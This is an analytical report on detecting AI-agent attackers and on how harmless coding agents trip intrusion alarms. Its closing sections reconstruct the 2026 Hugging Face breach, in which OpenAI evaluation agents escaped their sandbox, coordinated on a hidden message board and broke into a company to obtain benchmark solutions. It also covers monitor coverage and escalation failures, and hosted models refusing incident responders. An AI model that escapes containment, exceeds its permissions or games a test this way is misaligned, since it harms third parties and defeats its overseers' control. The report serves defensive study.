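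In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential agents, or about one per million attempts. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person who had followed the planted instructions. They published the count in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how common such agents are today. The count was uncertain even then, because an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like any other program.

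Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore built decoys that don't depend on them. To get a password from one of their services, a visitor must first do something revealing, such as write a short explanation of a change or state which model it uses. They define how well such a requirement g separates attackers as

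δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))],

where A and B are two different combinations of model and harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each response, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose one model calls a change an "update" 70% of the time and a "fix" 30% of the time, while another does so 20% and 80% of the time. The distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. It would be 0 if both wrote exactly alike and 1 if their answers never overlapped.

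Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model out of 15 in about 90% of cases by combining what agents said about themselves with how they wrote. In a separate test, they identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, using clues such as how long the harness waits before it cuts off a slow command. When they told agents to give a false name, the stated names became useless, but the writing style still helped. The method assumes the attacker is an agent and determines which one. The results don't show how often the decoys would mistake a person for an agent, and the method can't correctly identify a model outside the 15.

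Agents can also recognize decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. *Honeyval* (2026), which tests decoys run by language models, therefore lets an agent report that it has found a honeypot and leave.

### Agents on a network with detectors

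In a laboratory, researchers know about every attack, including those the detectors miss. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 attacks on two simulated networks, one modeled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out every attack, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was also an AI agent, either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. It read alerts from ordinary security software and had 30 minutes to prepare.

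In the table, a machine counts as taken over if the attacker gained full control of it. Detection time runs from the attacker's first visible action to the defender's first alert or response.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over per run | Runs detected | Time to detection | Runs never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2–8 | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 1 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6–12 | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 2 |
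| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 10–90 minutes | 0 |
| Two organizations | alias2-mini | 0–2 | 1 of 5 | 16 minutes | 1 |

The last row includes three runs without a usable detection time. Balassone and colleagues write that three attacks went undetected, but their detailed results list four.

The alerts came mostly from network scans and repeated password guesses. Balassone and colleagues found that the agent used the same early techniques whichever group it was imitating. The agent did not use standard methods of hiding, such as disguising network traffic, in any run. In eight of the ten attacks on the company, however, it took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines, and could then give commands through a channel that the network detectors treated as legitimate.

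The attacker took over every machine in the run with the fastest alert, which came after eight minutes, so early detection didn't decide the outcome. The other network held out mainly because its design kept the attacker away from the important machines. Changing the default passwords on security tools beforehand also helped more than anything the defender did during the attack.

Detectors may have raised alerts in some of the runs counted as undetected, and the defending agent may have failed to act on them. In one of these runs, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses. The same security software raised alerts for password guessing in other runs, so it probably did here too. The study doesn't distinguish attacks that triggered no alert from attacks whose alerts the defending agent ignored. Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers, makes the attack software and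 the smaller model.

### The missing comparison with human attackers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with human attackers, whom Balassone and colleagues' study did not include. Ten professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall.

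ARTEMIS worked much as the professionals did, scanning for targets, probing them and then trying to break in. But it ran up to eight copies of itself at once, so it could follow several leads in parallel, whereas a person sometimes noted a lead and never returned to it. The study didn't measure detection. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues plan to connect their records to security monitoring in future work. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents that simulate attacks, also leaves the agents' detectability to later research, though it notes that standard tools record traces of their actions.

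No published study seems to have run people and agents against the same detectors and compared the alerts. As with network classifiers, a fair test would need fixed detector settings and harmless background activity. It would also need identical copies of the network and the same goals for every attacker. For each step of an attack, researchers would record whether the telemetry contained it, whether and how quickly a rule fired, and whether anyone responded.

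A single detection rate for each group could mislead, because people and agents may use techniques in different proportions. If w is the share of steps that use a technique and r is the share of those steps that detectors catch, overall recall R is the sum of w · r over all techniques. With subscript A for agents and H for humans, the difference splits into two parts:

R_A − R_H = Σ (w_A − w_H) · r_H + Σ w_A · (r_A − r_H).

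The first sum reflects differences in which techniques agents and people choose, and the second reflects differences in how well detectors recognize the same technique when an agent uses it instead of a person. Suppose detectors catch 80% of password guesses and 20% of logins with stolen passwords, whether the attacker is a person or an agent. People use the two techniques equally often, while agents guess passwords 80% of the time and use stolen ones 20% of the time. Recall is then 50% for people and 68% for agents, and the whole difference comes from the choice of techniques.

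To test the effect of speed separately, researchers could slow some agents to a human pace and replay some human attacks at machine speed, as far as the network's responses allow. If slowed agents were as easy to detect as people, speed would explain the difference in detection between the two; otherwise, the explanation would have to lie in what agents do. The study would also need many more attackers than Lin and colleagues had, since they acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests.

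### Which intrusions become known

The known cases are a biased sample, because someone had to detect each intrusion and then recognize that an agent was behind it. For example, if agents carry out 20 noisy intrusions and 80 quiet ones, and investigators identify half of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones, the known cases will be ten noisy and four quiet. About 71% of the known cases will be noisy, compared with 20% of all cases.

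The signs investigators use to identify agents also limit what the published cases can show. Sysdig inferred that an attacker was an agent from comments in the code, oddly formatted commands and obedience to planted text. Investigators might mistake an agent that left no comments and ignored planted text for a person or an ordinary script, so the published cases can't show how common those traits are among agents. Anthropic can see only attackers who use Claude. Its misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 tracked groups, which shows there is much more activity than the few famous cases, though not all misuse is intrusion.

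Decoys also bias the evidence. The Langflow server in the JADEPUFFER case was probably one, since Clark mentions text planted for the attacker and describes a stolen file as saved "inside the jail and logged as a captured artifact". The planted message in the container case also suggests a decoy, or at least a server with traps. Decoys attract attackers who look for poorly protected servers on the internet, but miss those who choose one company and enter through an employee's account. They also record everything, so a detailed log from a decoy doesn't show that a real victim would have noticed the attack.

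### Familiar techniques or a new kind of attack

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that the variety and scale of agents' attacks create a new detection problem. Older automated attacks ran the same steps on every victim, so one signature could stop them all, whereas agents can vary their steps and hide among the legitimate agents that companies already use. They therefore expect detection of agents to lag significantly behind detection of conventional attacks, but they say that almost nothing is known about how such agents behave. One of their examples of code that changes, PROMPTFLUX, was still experimental.

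Clark partly agrees, writing that an agent leaves a different fingerprint on every target and that signatures based on an attacker's usual commands will quickly lose value. But he thinks detectors can still recognize the attacker's goals, such as reading passwords or copying a database. His summary of the May 10 case is fairly modest: "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." The law firm Mishcon de Reya draws a similar lesson from JADEPUFFER, that organizations will continue to be breached through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and excessive privileges.

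The evidence so far suggests that agents use familiar techniques faster and at lower cost. The agents that Balassone and colleagues tested varied their later steps but all began with scans and password guesses. Some of this sameness may come from using one model with one set of tools. Even so, the published cases also combine new command text with well-known actions, as the Pyramid of Pain predicts. Agents don't seem to vary at random either, since Pasquini and colleagues could use decoys to tell models apart by their habits. Those habits may change with each new model, so a detector that learned them would need regular updates.

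Speed matters more in practice than variety. It can help detectors, because thousands of password guesses in a few minutes are conspicuous. But it also leaves less time for triage. In one of Balassone and colleagues' runs, an undetected agent took 84 minutes to gain control of a company's whole domain, the system that controls its accounts and machines.

The selection effect limits this conclusion, because an agent that used truly new methods would be the least likely to appear among known cases. A rule based on familiar signs such as separators and shortened output would also flag a company's own coding agents, because these features make results easier for any agent to read.

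## Harmless coding agents that set off alarms meant for intruders

Agents also change the ordinary activity that detectors must distinguish from attacks. A coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor runs on a programmer's computer under the programmer's account. It reads files, installs software, runs commands and sometimes controls a browser, and intruders do most of these things too. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines what happened when such agents ran on customers' machines with behavioral rules written to catch intruders.

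### A week of Sophos's telemetry

The study covers seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026. It counts a rule only if a coding agent, or a program the agent launched directly or indirectly, triggered it. Some rules block the action, while others silently record it.

Of the hits on blocking rules, 56.2% were for credential access (attempts to read stored passwords and keys) and 28.8% were for execution (suspicious ways of running code). Of the hits on silent rules, 38.5% were for evasion and 34.0% were for command and control (the traffic through which an attacker directs a machine from outside). Sophos explains that agents make network calls, start other programs and write commands in some of the same ways intruders do.

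These shares don't show how often agents set off rules. Credential access could make up 56.2% of the hits whether agents triggered a rule on one in ten of the machines they ran on or one in 10,000. Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents or compare agents with programmers who work without them. It also counted machines rather than events, so a machine with 100 hits on a rule counts the same as a machine with one.

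The sample may be small. The three largest blocking shares, 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1%, match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 when rounded, and no smaller total fits. The shares for the four credential rules fit a total of 47. The true totals could be multiples of these numbers. Sophos calls its data a first pass and says the shift is not large yet but the trend is clear. However, the data cover only one week, which is too short to show a trend.

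The credential rule that fired most often detects programs using Windows' own decryption function to unlock passwords saved in a browser. Claude Code set it off through GStack, an add-on that lets an agent control a browser. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly harmless, but that the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's password store, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Sophos writes that the listing alone would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

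Sophos wrote another rule more than five years ago to catch a way of formatting commands that attackers used as a mild disguise. Agents now format some of their commands similarly, so Sophos has had to narrow the rule. This is an example of concept drift in the strict sense.

### Trying another tool after a block

In one case, Codex tried to install Python from the official website. It first used a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a Sophos rule blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in tool, which another rule blocked.

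Persistence of this kind used to suggest that a person was at the keyboard. A simple script runs a fixed list of commands and stops or repeats itself when one fails, while a human intruder works out what went wrong and tries something else. Few harmless programs switched tools after being blocked, so this behavior was good evidence of an attack in progress.

How good the evidence is depends on a ratio. If S stands for switching tools after a block, seeing S multiplies the odds that an intruder is present by

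P(S | intruder) / P(S | harmless).

Suppose half of intruders switch tools after a block, and one in 1,000 harmless programs does. Intruders are then 500 times as likely as harmless programs to switch. If harmless agents raise the rate among harmless programs to one in 20, intruders are only 10 times as likely to switch, although their own behavior hasn't changed.

The sign was never perfect. *Codex Red*, a report by another security company, Huntress, on a compromised Linux machine, describes a malicious script with five built-in download methods, which it tried in turn until one worked. But the script's author had to list the methods beforehand, whereas an agent can come up with the next one after reading the error.

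Sophos's product also has a mode meant for attacks by people at a keyboard. Walsh explains in *Context-sensitive defenses in Sophos Endpoint* that this mode blocks actions that are usually harmless but commonly abused by attackers. It accounts for the 4.1% share. In every case Sophos examined, an agent had tried to run a little-known program, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

### How fast these alerts are growing

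*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, a company that automates alert triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. These AI-related alerts rose 685%, or nearly eightfold, from February to June 2026. Part of that growth may come from monitoring more companies, because Intezer added customers during the period, but Fishbein doesn't give the number of customers.

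Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three categories. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Category | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure but no break-in, such as an agent running with its safeguards off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
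| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

The definition of noise excludes false alarms from newer rules, so it assumes the cause of the noise. The label "AI-related" is also broad enough to include phishing emails that imitate AI companies, and Fishbein attributes the genuine attack activity to those emails. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent.

The false alarms can look very serious. Several customers' detectors reported ransomware when someone installed the genuine Claude desktop app. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all critical alerts when a developer's agent set up a command-line environment. Because so many of the alerts came from one rule at one company, the percentages could be quite different for another set of customers.

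Intezer's software judged 79.8% of the alerts harmless, closed 81.7% automatically and passed 5.4% to an analyst. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, without having judged them harmless. Fishbein doesn't report how many of the real exposures were among them.

In one of these exposures, an agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one of them. In another, an agent opened a tunnel from the internet to a company machine. The main risk was agents running without approval prompts, which let them act without asking the user. These agents were also the largest source of false alarms, so a rule against running this way flags a great deal of harmless work along with the real risk.

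False alarms made up a much smaller share of cases in Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, which reviewed 86 cases that the company's analysts had tagged as AI activity in the year to June 2026. Of these, 34 were real attacks, mostly fake AI software, 25 were harmless developer tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Attacks made up 40% of these cases but 0.02% of Intezer's alerts, probably because Sophos counted cases that analysts had worked on, after triage had removed most of the false alarms. The 25 harmless cases still took up analysts' time.

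### Exempting an agent and everything it starts

An obvious remedy is to use the process tree, the record of which program started which, to help separate agents' work from intruders' work. An engineer can set a rule to ignore any action whose parent process, or an earlier ancestor, is a known coding agent. The Hacker News also suggests exceptions based on the agent's working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from.

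The Linux machine that Huntress investigated in spring 2026 shows why exempting coding agents from alerts is appealing. At least two groups of attackers had broken in, while the owner was using Codex to build web applications and look for the malware. Both Codex's commands and the attackers' commands set off alerts. One Codex command only checked whether the owner's application was responding, but it looked like an intruder surveying the machine. The analysts had to read Codex's session logs to tell its commands from the attackers'. Because the attackers weren't working through Codex, exempting it would have removed the false alarms and kept the alerts about the attackers.

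A blanket exemption for coding agents would also hide attackers who work through them. Instructions hidden in a file or web page can hijack an agent, and a malicious package that the agent installs runs as its descendant process. Fishbein mentions a documented attack in which malicious code ran freely because someone had started a coding agent with its approval prompts off. If agents cause 1,000 alerts a month at a company and two of those come from hijacked agents, the exemption would suppress those two along with the 998 false alarms.

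If many companies exempted their own coding agents from these alarms, attackers would have a new reason to hijack those agents. None of the attacks Intezer confirmed came through a company's own agent, but that record is a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen after an exemption.

Process trees can also be misleading. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software that detects language model agents on company computers. Some of the test scripts contacted ordinary web services instead of a language model, yet produced the same process trees as the real agents. In a first run, the software also attributed a server started by the test to the coding agent that was running the whole experiment. This was literally correct, because the agent was an ancestor of the server, but an exemption for the agent applied in the same way would have covered everything in the experiment.

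### Relaxing some rules and keeping others

Sophos proposes adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others alone. Reading stored passwords or writing to the Windows startup folder is risky whoever does it, so rules that detect these actions should still trigger alerts. The Hacker News separates execution noise, such as repeated downloads and oddly formatted commands, from anything that involves credentials.

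Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, gives similar advice in a post on the July 2026 Hugging Face breach. It suggests relaxing rules on routine actions, such as repeated package installations, depending on the parent process and what the machine is for. It would keep rules on collecting or using credentials, connecting to unusual destinations and setting programs to restart themselves, even when the activity comes from an approved agent.

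This is safer than a blanket exemption, but it may leave most of the noise. In Sophos's week of data, credential-access rules caused 56.2% of the blocking hits, and both companies want to keep those rules. Relaxing every execution rule would have removed at most 28.8% of the hits.

Elastic's logs of its own staff's agents show why credential rules are prone to false alarms. Agents constantly read configuration files that hold connection settings and often passwords. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months, or roughly 200 per machine per day. A rule that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of these events would raise about 13,000 false alarms, which is the base-rate problem that Axelsson described.

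Elastic suggests learning what is normal for each machine. If agents on a machine usually read about four credential files a day, 20 reads in an hour from outside the current project are worth investigating. This would reveal an agent searching for every password it can find, but not one that takes a single useful key. The logs record whether an agent or a person issued a command, but they omit the agent's instructions and reasoning, so defenders can detect a hijacked agent only by its actions.

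Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show whether they were harmless. On July 23, 2026, Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent a password to a temporary web address, made a local application reachable from the internet, and set up programs to keep the connection alive after a restart. Elastic found this consistent with a developer managing a dashboard remotely, but also with something more serious, and did not decide which it was. It advises against automatically closing such alerts just because a trusted agent started the process.

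Defenders can also use the process tree to group alerts rather than suppress them. A rule that Elastic (2026) updated in November raises a critical alert when two or more different detections occur under the same agent. An attack usually sets off several rules, so this should help analysts find the serious cases. But harmless agents can set off several rules too, as Codex did while trying to install Python. The rule also excludes nine kinds of detection from its count, including some for credential access and persistence by AI tools. If the reason is that harmless agents trigger these detections too often, then false alarms have already led Elastic to leave out some of the evidence it considers most important.

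Companies can also change what agents can do. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* describes a rule that flags agents started without approval prompts, with exceptions for particular machines or groups of users, such as isolated test systems. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine that holds no unnecessary passwords. An agent there has few credentials to read, so an alert about credential access would again be fairly good evidence of an attack. But the agent can no longer do some of the work people want, such as using a browser in which the user is already logged in.

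## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as its victim's detectors saw it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, with no attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, and broke in to get it. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

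When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement four days later. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

### Two days outside and two and a half days inside

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hatagale points out in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents spent only about two and a half of those four and a half days inside the company's systems. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which dates the compromise to July 11 through 13. The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

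| Date | Main activity | Recovered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base on a third party's machine | 3,779 |
| Friday, July 10 | Gathering information | 1,135 |
| Saturday, July 11 | Entering Hugging Face and gaining administrator rights | 7,677 |
| Sunday, July 12 | Exploring the internal network and source code | 3,892 |
| Monday, July 13 | Copying data and cleaning up, until staff cut network access | 1,130 |

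About 28% of the 17,600 logged actions came before July 11, while the agents were still outside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's detectors can't have seen all of the rest, because the agents kept working from their outside base. The count comes from the agents' own logs, which, according to Hatagale, Hugging Face retrieved from that base after the attack. One logged action may have left no trace in Hugging Face's telemetry, or dozens, so the count doesn't show how many chances the detectors had to catch the agents.

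Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says the agents operated unchecked inside Hugging Face from July 9 to 13. Those dates conflict with the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and would nearly double the time the detectors had.

### From the first signals to the first response

Several of Hugging Face's security layers raised signals during the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the timeline, mentions two of them: runtime analysis, which monitors programs as they run, and a SIEM, which collects logs from many systems and checks them against detection rules. Hugging Face had also set up language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in the telemetry, and it says that correlating those signals flagged the breach.

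Correlation can turn weak signals into a strong one. Imagine that an intruder is present on one machine in 10,000, and that three kinds of alert are each 20 times as common on a machine with an intruder as on one without. If the alerts are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds:

odds after three alerts = (1 / 9,999) × 20 × 20 × 20 ≈ 0.8.

With one alert, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 500, which few analysts would act on. The chance rises to about 44% with all three. That figure assumes the alerts are independent, which is a strong assumption because a single harmless job can set off several rules. A language model that reads the commands behind the alerts may recognize such a job, which a simple count of alerts can't do. But Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the pipeline's false positive rate or the share of attacks it misses, and one success is not enough to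 estimate either.

The system correlated the signals but underrated their severity, so it didn't page the on-call engineers. ZenML, Hatagale and Kaspersky all describe the failure this way. noze instead blames missing correlation, which contradicts Hugging Face's disclosure. noze may have confused correlating the signals with rating their severity, since it also mentions that the severity of the alerts wasn't raised as it should have been.

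Deciding whether to page someone takes more than the probability of an attack. If p is that probability, L the extra damage from waiting until someone looks at the queue, and c the cost of a page, then paging is worthwhile when

p · L > c.

If paging someone costs $500 in lost sleep and overtime and p is 44%, the page is worthwhile whenever waiting would cost more than about $1,100. An intruder with administrator rights could easily do far more damage. A triage system can therefore estimate p well and still fail by underestimating L or by using a threshold meant for routine alerts.

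When staff did act, they traced the break-in to the software that reads dataset settings, shut that software down and cut internal network access. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says this happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. The agents had done much of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

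If a Hugging Face engineer had been paged promptly and started work late on Saturday night, they might have prevented most of the roughly 5,000 actions the agents took on Sunday and Monday. According to noze, the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines managed together) at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, and their last recorded action came more than 39 hours later. By contrast, the last stage of the database theft that Sysdig recorded in May took less than six minutes, too little time for almost any human response.

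But this assumes that the system had connected the signals by then, and neither ZenML nor Hatagale gives the hour when it did. If it connected them by Saturday evening, the missed page caused a delay of about a day and a half. If it connected them only on Monday morning, the missed page caused a delay of a few hours at most, and slow detection was the larger problem.

Kaspersky also criticizes Hugging Face for ignoring attempts that its defenses had blocked. Over several days, the agents tried to make Hugging Face's servers fetch data from addresses that should have been off limits, and Kaspersky writes that nobody reacted. Hatagale's summary supports part of this account. A list of permitted addresses did stop such a request, and the agents then found another way in. The summary doesn't mention whether the block raised an alert or whether anyone saw it.

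If the blocked attempts began before July 11, they may have been the earliest warning available. But an alert for each one would probably have been useless, because anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face and some uploads will contain bad addresses by mistake. Kaspersky's more practical suggestion is to raise the priority automatically when the number of blocked attempts or errors jumps. This approach is well suited to detecting agents, since they tend to try many routes that fail.

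### Hosted models that refused to read the attack logs

Hugging Face also used language models to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. noze and Hatagale identify the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hatagale adds that the models refused a large part of the work, which suggests that they did some of it.

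The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the analysis didn't send attack data or stolen passwords outside the company. Hugging Face estimates that analysis with language models took hours instead of days. The staff also used GLM-5.2 to work out how the agents had encoded stolen data, which let them find about four times as many exposed passwords and keys as a plain text search had.

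The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face are also detectors, and these refusals were false positives. An investigator who asks what attack code does may send the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it. A classifier that reads only the text must therefore either let some attackers through or block some defenders.

Anthropic had openly chosen to block some defenders. The Stack quotes its June 30 statement that it deliberately set its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless, and that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. That may be sensible if helping one attacker does much more harm than refusing many defenders. But refusing defenders does more harm than usual when they are responding to a break-in.

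An open-weight model helped the defenders while closed models carried out the attack, which Sophos finds ironic because people had predicted the reverse. OpenAI had turned off the closed models' safeguards itself for the test. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a hosted one whose safeguards had been bypassed.

Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it doesn't regard the refusals as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The refusals affected the investigation of the logs, not the pipeline that flagged the breach, so they can't explain why staff responded late.

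### Elastic's rules, matched to the attack afterward

Elastic used the public accounts to match the stages of the attack to rules its customers can already use. It recommends focusing on four kinds of activity.

| Activity | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
| Running code on a dataset worker | A worker that starts a command line or a download program |
| Collecting passwords and keys | A program that searches files and settings for them |
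| Using them | Unusual logins, or bursts of requests for stored secrets |
| Communicating with the outside | A new program, or one related to an AI agent, that contacts an unusual address |

Elastic's mapping supports the view that much of the attack was familiar behavior, but it doesn't measure what the rules would have caught, because Elastic chose them after it knew what the agents had done. Elastic also doesn't claim that the rules cover everything the agents tried. It lists 22 rules for cloud and cluster activity alone and gives no false positive rates. A company that turned on all 22 might get so many false alarms that it missed the real alerts, which is roughly what Hugging Face's triage system was meant to prevent.

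Elastic also replayed the attack through Attack Discovery, its product for grouping alerts with a language model, and the product assembled the stages into one chain. But the replay used mock data that Elastic created from the public reports. This data contains the traces Elastic expected the attack to leave, so the replay can't show whether some would have been missing in practice.

In their first theft, according to Hatagale, the agents got a worker to reveal its own passwords before they had run any code on it. A rule triggered by the worker starting an unexpected program would have had nothing to detect at that point, so even a rule that fits a stage of the attack can fire late. Rules about data leaving the network also had little to detect, because Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, or 0.3% of the total.

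Hatagale proposes a better test, in which a company replays the recorded actions on a monitored system, notes which action first sets off each detector, and checks whether the same detectors fire on legitimate dataset jobs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, shows representative commands from the 17,613 actions, but someone would still have to run such commands on a real network to produce telemetry. The count of actions should start when the agents enter the victim's network. Otherwise even a perfect detector would appear to have missed the first 4,914.

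### Signs that the intruder was an agent

Elastic lists several traits that it credits to Hugging Face's responders, who thought them more typical of an autonomous agent than of a careful person:

- repeating actions that had already succeeded
- following a skilled step with a malformed or pointless command
- taking a route no person would choose, such as breaking into a company to solve a test exercise
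- mentioning the benchmark in searches and commands
- entering large amounts of invented or incoherent text
- leaving encryption keys and other evidence behind.

Elastic advises using these traits as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything. That seems wise, because Elastic doesn't report how often human intruders or harmless agents show the same traits, and harmless coding agents also repeat themselves and make syntax errors.

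Some of these traits will probably disappear quickly. The agent mentioned the benchmark because of its goal, and a criminal's agent would have no reason to do so. Only someone who knows the agent's goal can recognize its strange route, and Hugging Face learned the goal after the attack. Malformed commands and invented text should become rarer as models improve. An operator can also tell an agent to delete its keys, and human intruders leave evidence too.

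The repeated actions could last longer, depending on their cause. Elastic suggests that either several copies were working in parallel or an agent had lost track of what it had done. OpenAI's report supports the first explanation, at least in part, since agents in separate test runs reproduced the same steps against Hugging Face. The agents could share results through an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used it between July 7 and 13, though not all of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents had already developed ways to label messages and settle conflicts on the board. Better coordination of this kind, or better memory in each agent, would reduce the repetition.

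Hatagale recommends alerts for activity faster than a person could sustain. On the busiest day, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds for 24 hours. No single person could keep that up, but a team working in shifts with a few scripts could. On July 10, the average was only one action every 76 seconds. Speed is also the easiest trait for an operator to change, since the operator can make the agents wait between actions. Waiting would slow the attack, but the agents could still work through a weekend without stopping.

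### A failure to escalate, and some missing alerts

The public accounts suggest that the problem was mainly a failure to escalate familiar signals. Hatagale calls it "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes instead that companies can't see enough of what AI agents do. Paging the right engineer would have helped Hugging Face more than greater visibility, assuming its system had already connected the signals by Saturday night.

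The detectors apparently missed some activity too, but a human intruder could have exploited the same gaps, so they don't show that the detectors failed because an agent's behavior was new to them. Kaspersky writes that the agents used a single stolen key to register 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network without setting off an alert. They also used an internal machine's passwords from an outside machine, which Kaspersky considers easy to detect with few false alarms. After the breach, Hugging Face added tools that flag access tokens used from unexpected places.

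In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face writes that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The agents' activity gave the detectors more chances to fire, but it also made triage harder by adding evidence to sort through, which may have contributed to the wrong severity rating. A list of Hugging Face's alerts, with the time and severity of each, would show how much the added volume mattered.

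## OpenAI's monitoring of the agents behind the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it could see what Hugging Face couldn't, including the agents' written reasoning. Its staff also had warnings weeks before the breach. OpenAI describes these warnings and what staff did about them in its August 2026 technical report.

Monitoring can fail to stop an attack in three ways. There may be no monitor where the attack happens, the monitor may not recognize the attack, or nobody may act on the alert. Let c be the share of attacks that happen where a monitor is running, r the share of those that it flags, and a the share of flagged attacks that staff stop in time. The share of all attacks stopped is then

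c · r · a.

Suppose c is 40%, r is 90% and a is 50%. Monitoring then stops 18% of attacks. A monitor that flags 99% would raise this only to about 20%, while doubling coverage would raise it to 36%.

### The warnings from May to July

In test environments without internet access, the agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving each other notes on this server. By May 26 they had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. The table lists what OpenAI noticed and when.

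| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a port sweep | On-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it, and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
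| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Hugging Face recognized credentials that OpenAI had found | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link and disclosed it publicly the next day |

A port sweep is a port scan spread over many machines. Intruders have used port sweeps for decades, and an ordinary security tool caught this one. The responders also understood much of what was happening, since they found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the responders let the run continue. They may have thought the scanning was part of the exercise, since ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software.

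Eight days later, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, because what the earlier responders had learned hadn't reached them. Staff closed the flaw they had found and removed a shared password, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, about a day after evaluations resumed.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The initial view may explain the decision to resume, because someone who thinks the problem is a flaw in a server will consider it solved once the flaw is closed. But if an agent keeps looking for a way out, closing one flaw only delays it until it finds another.

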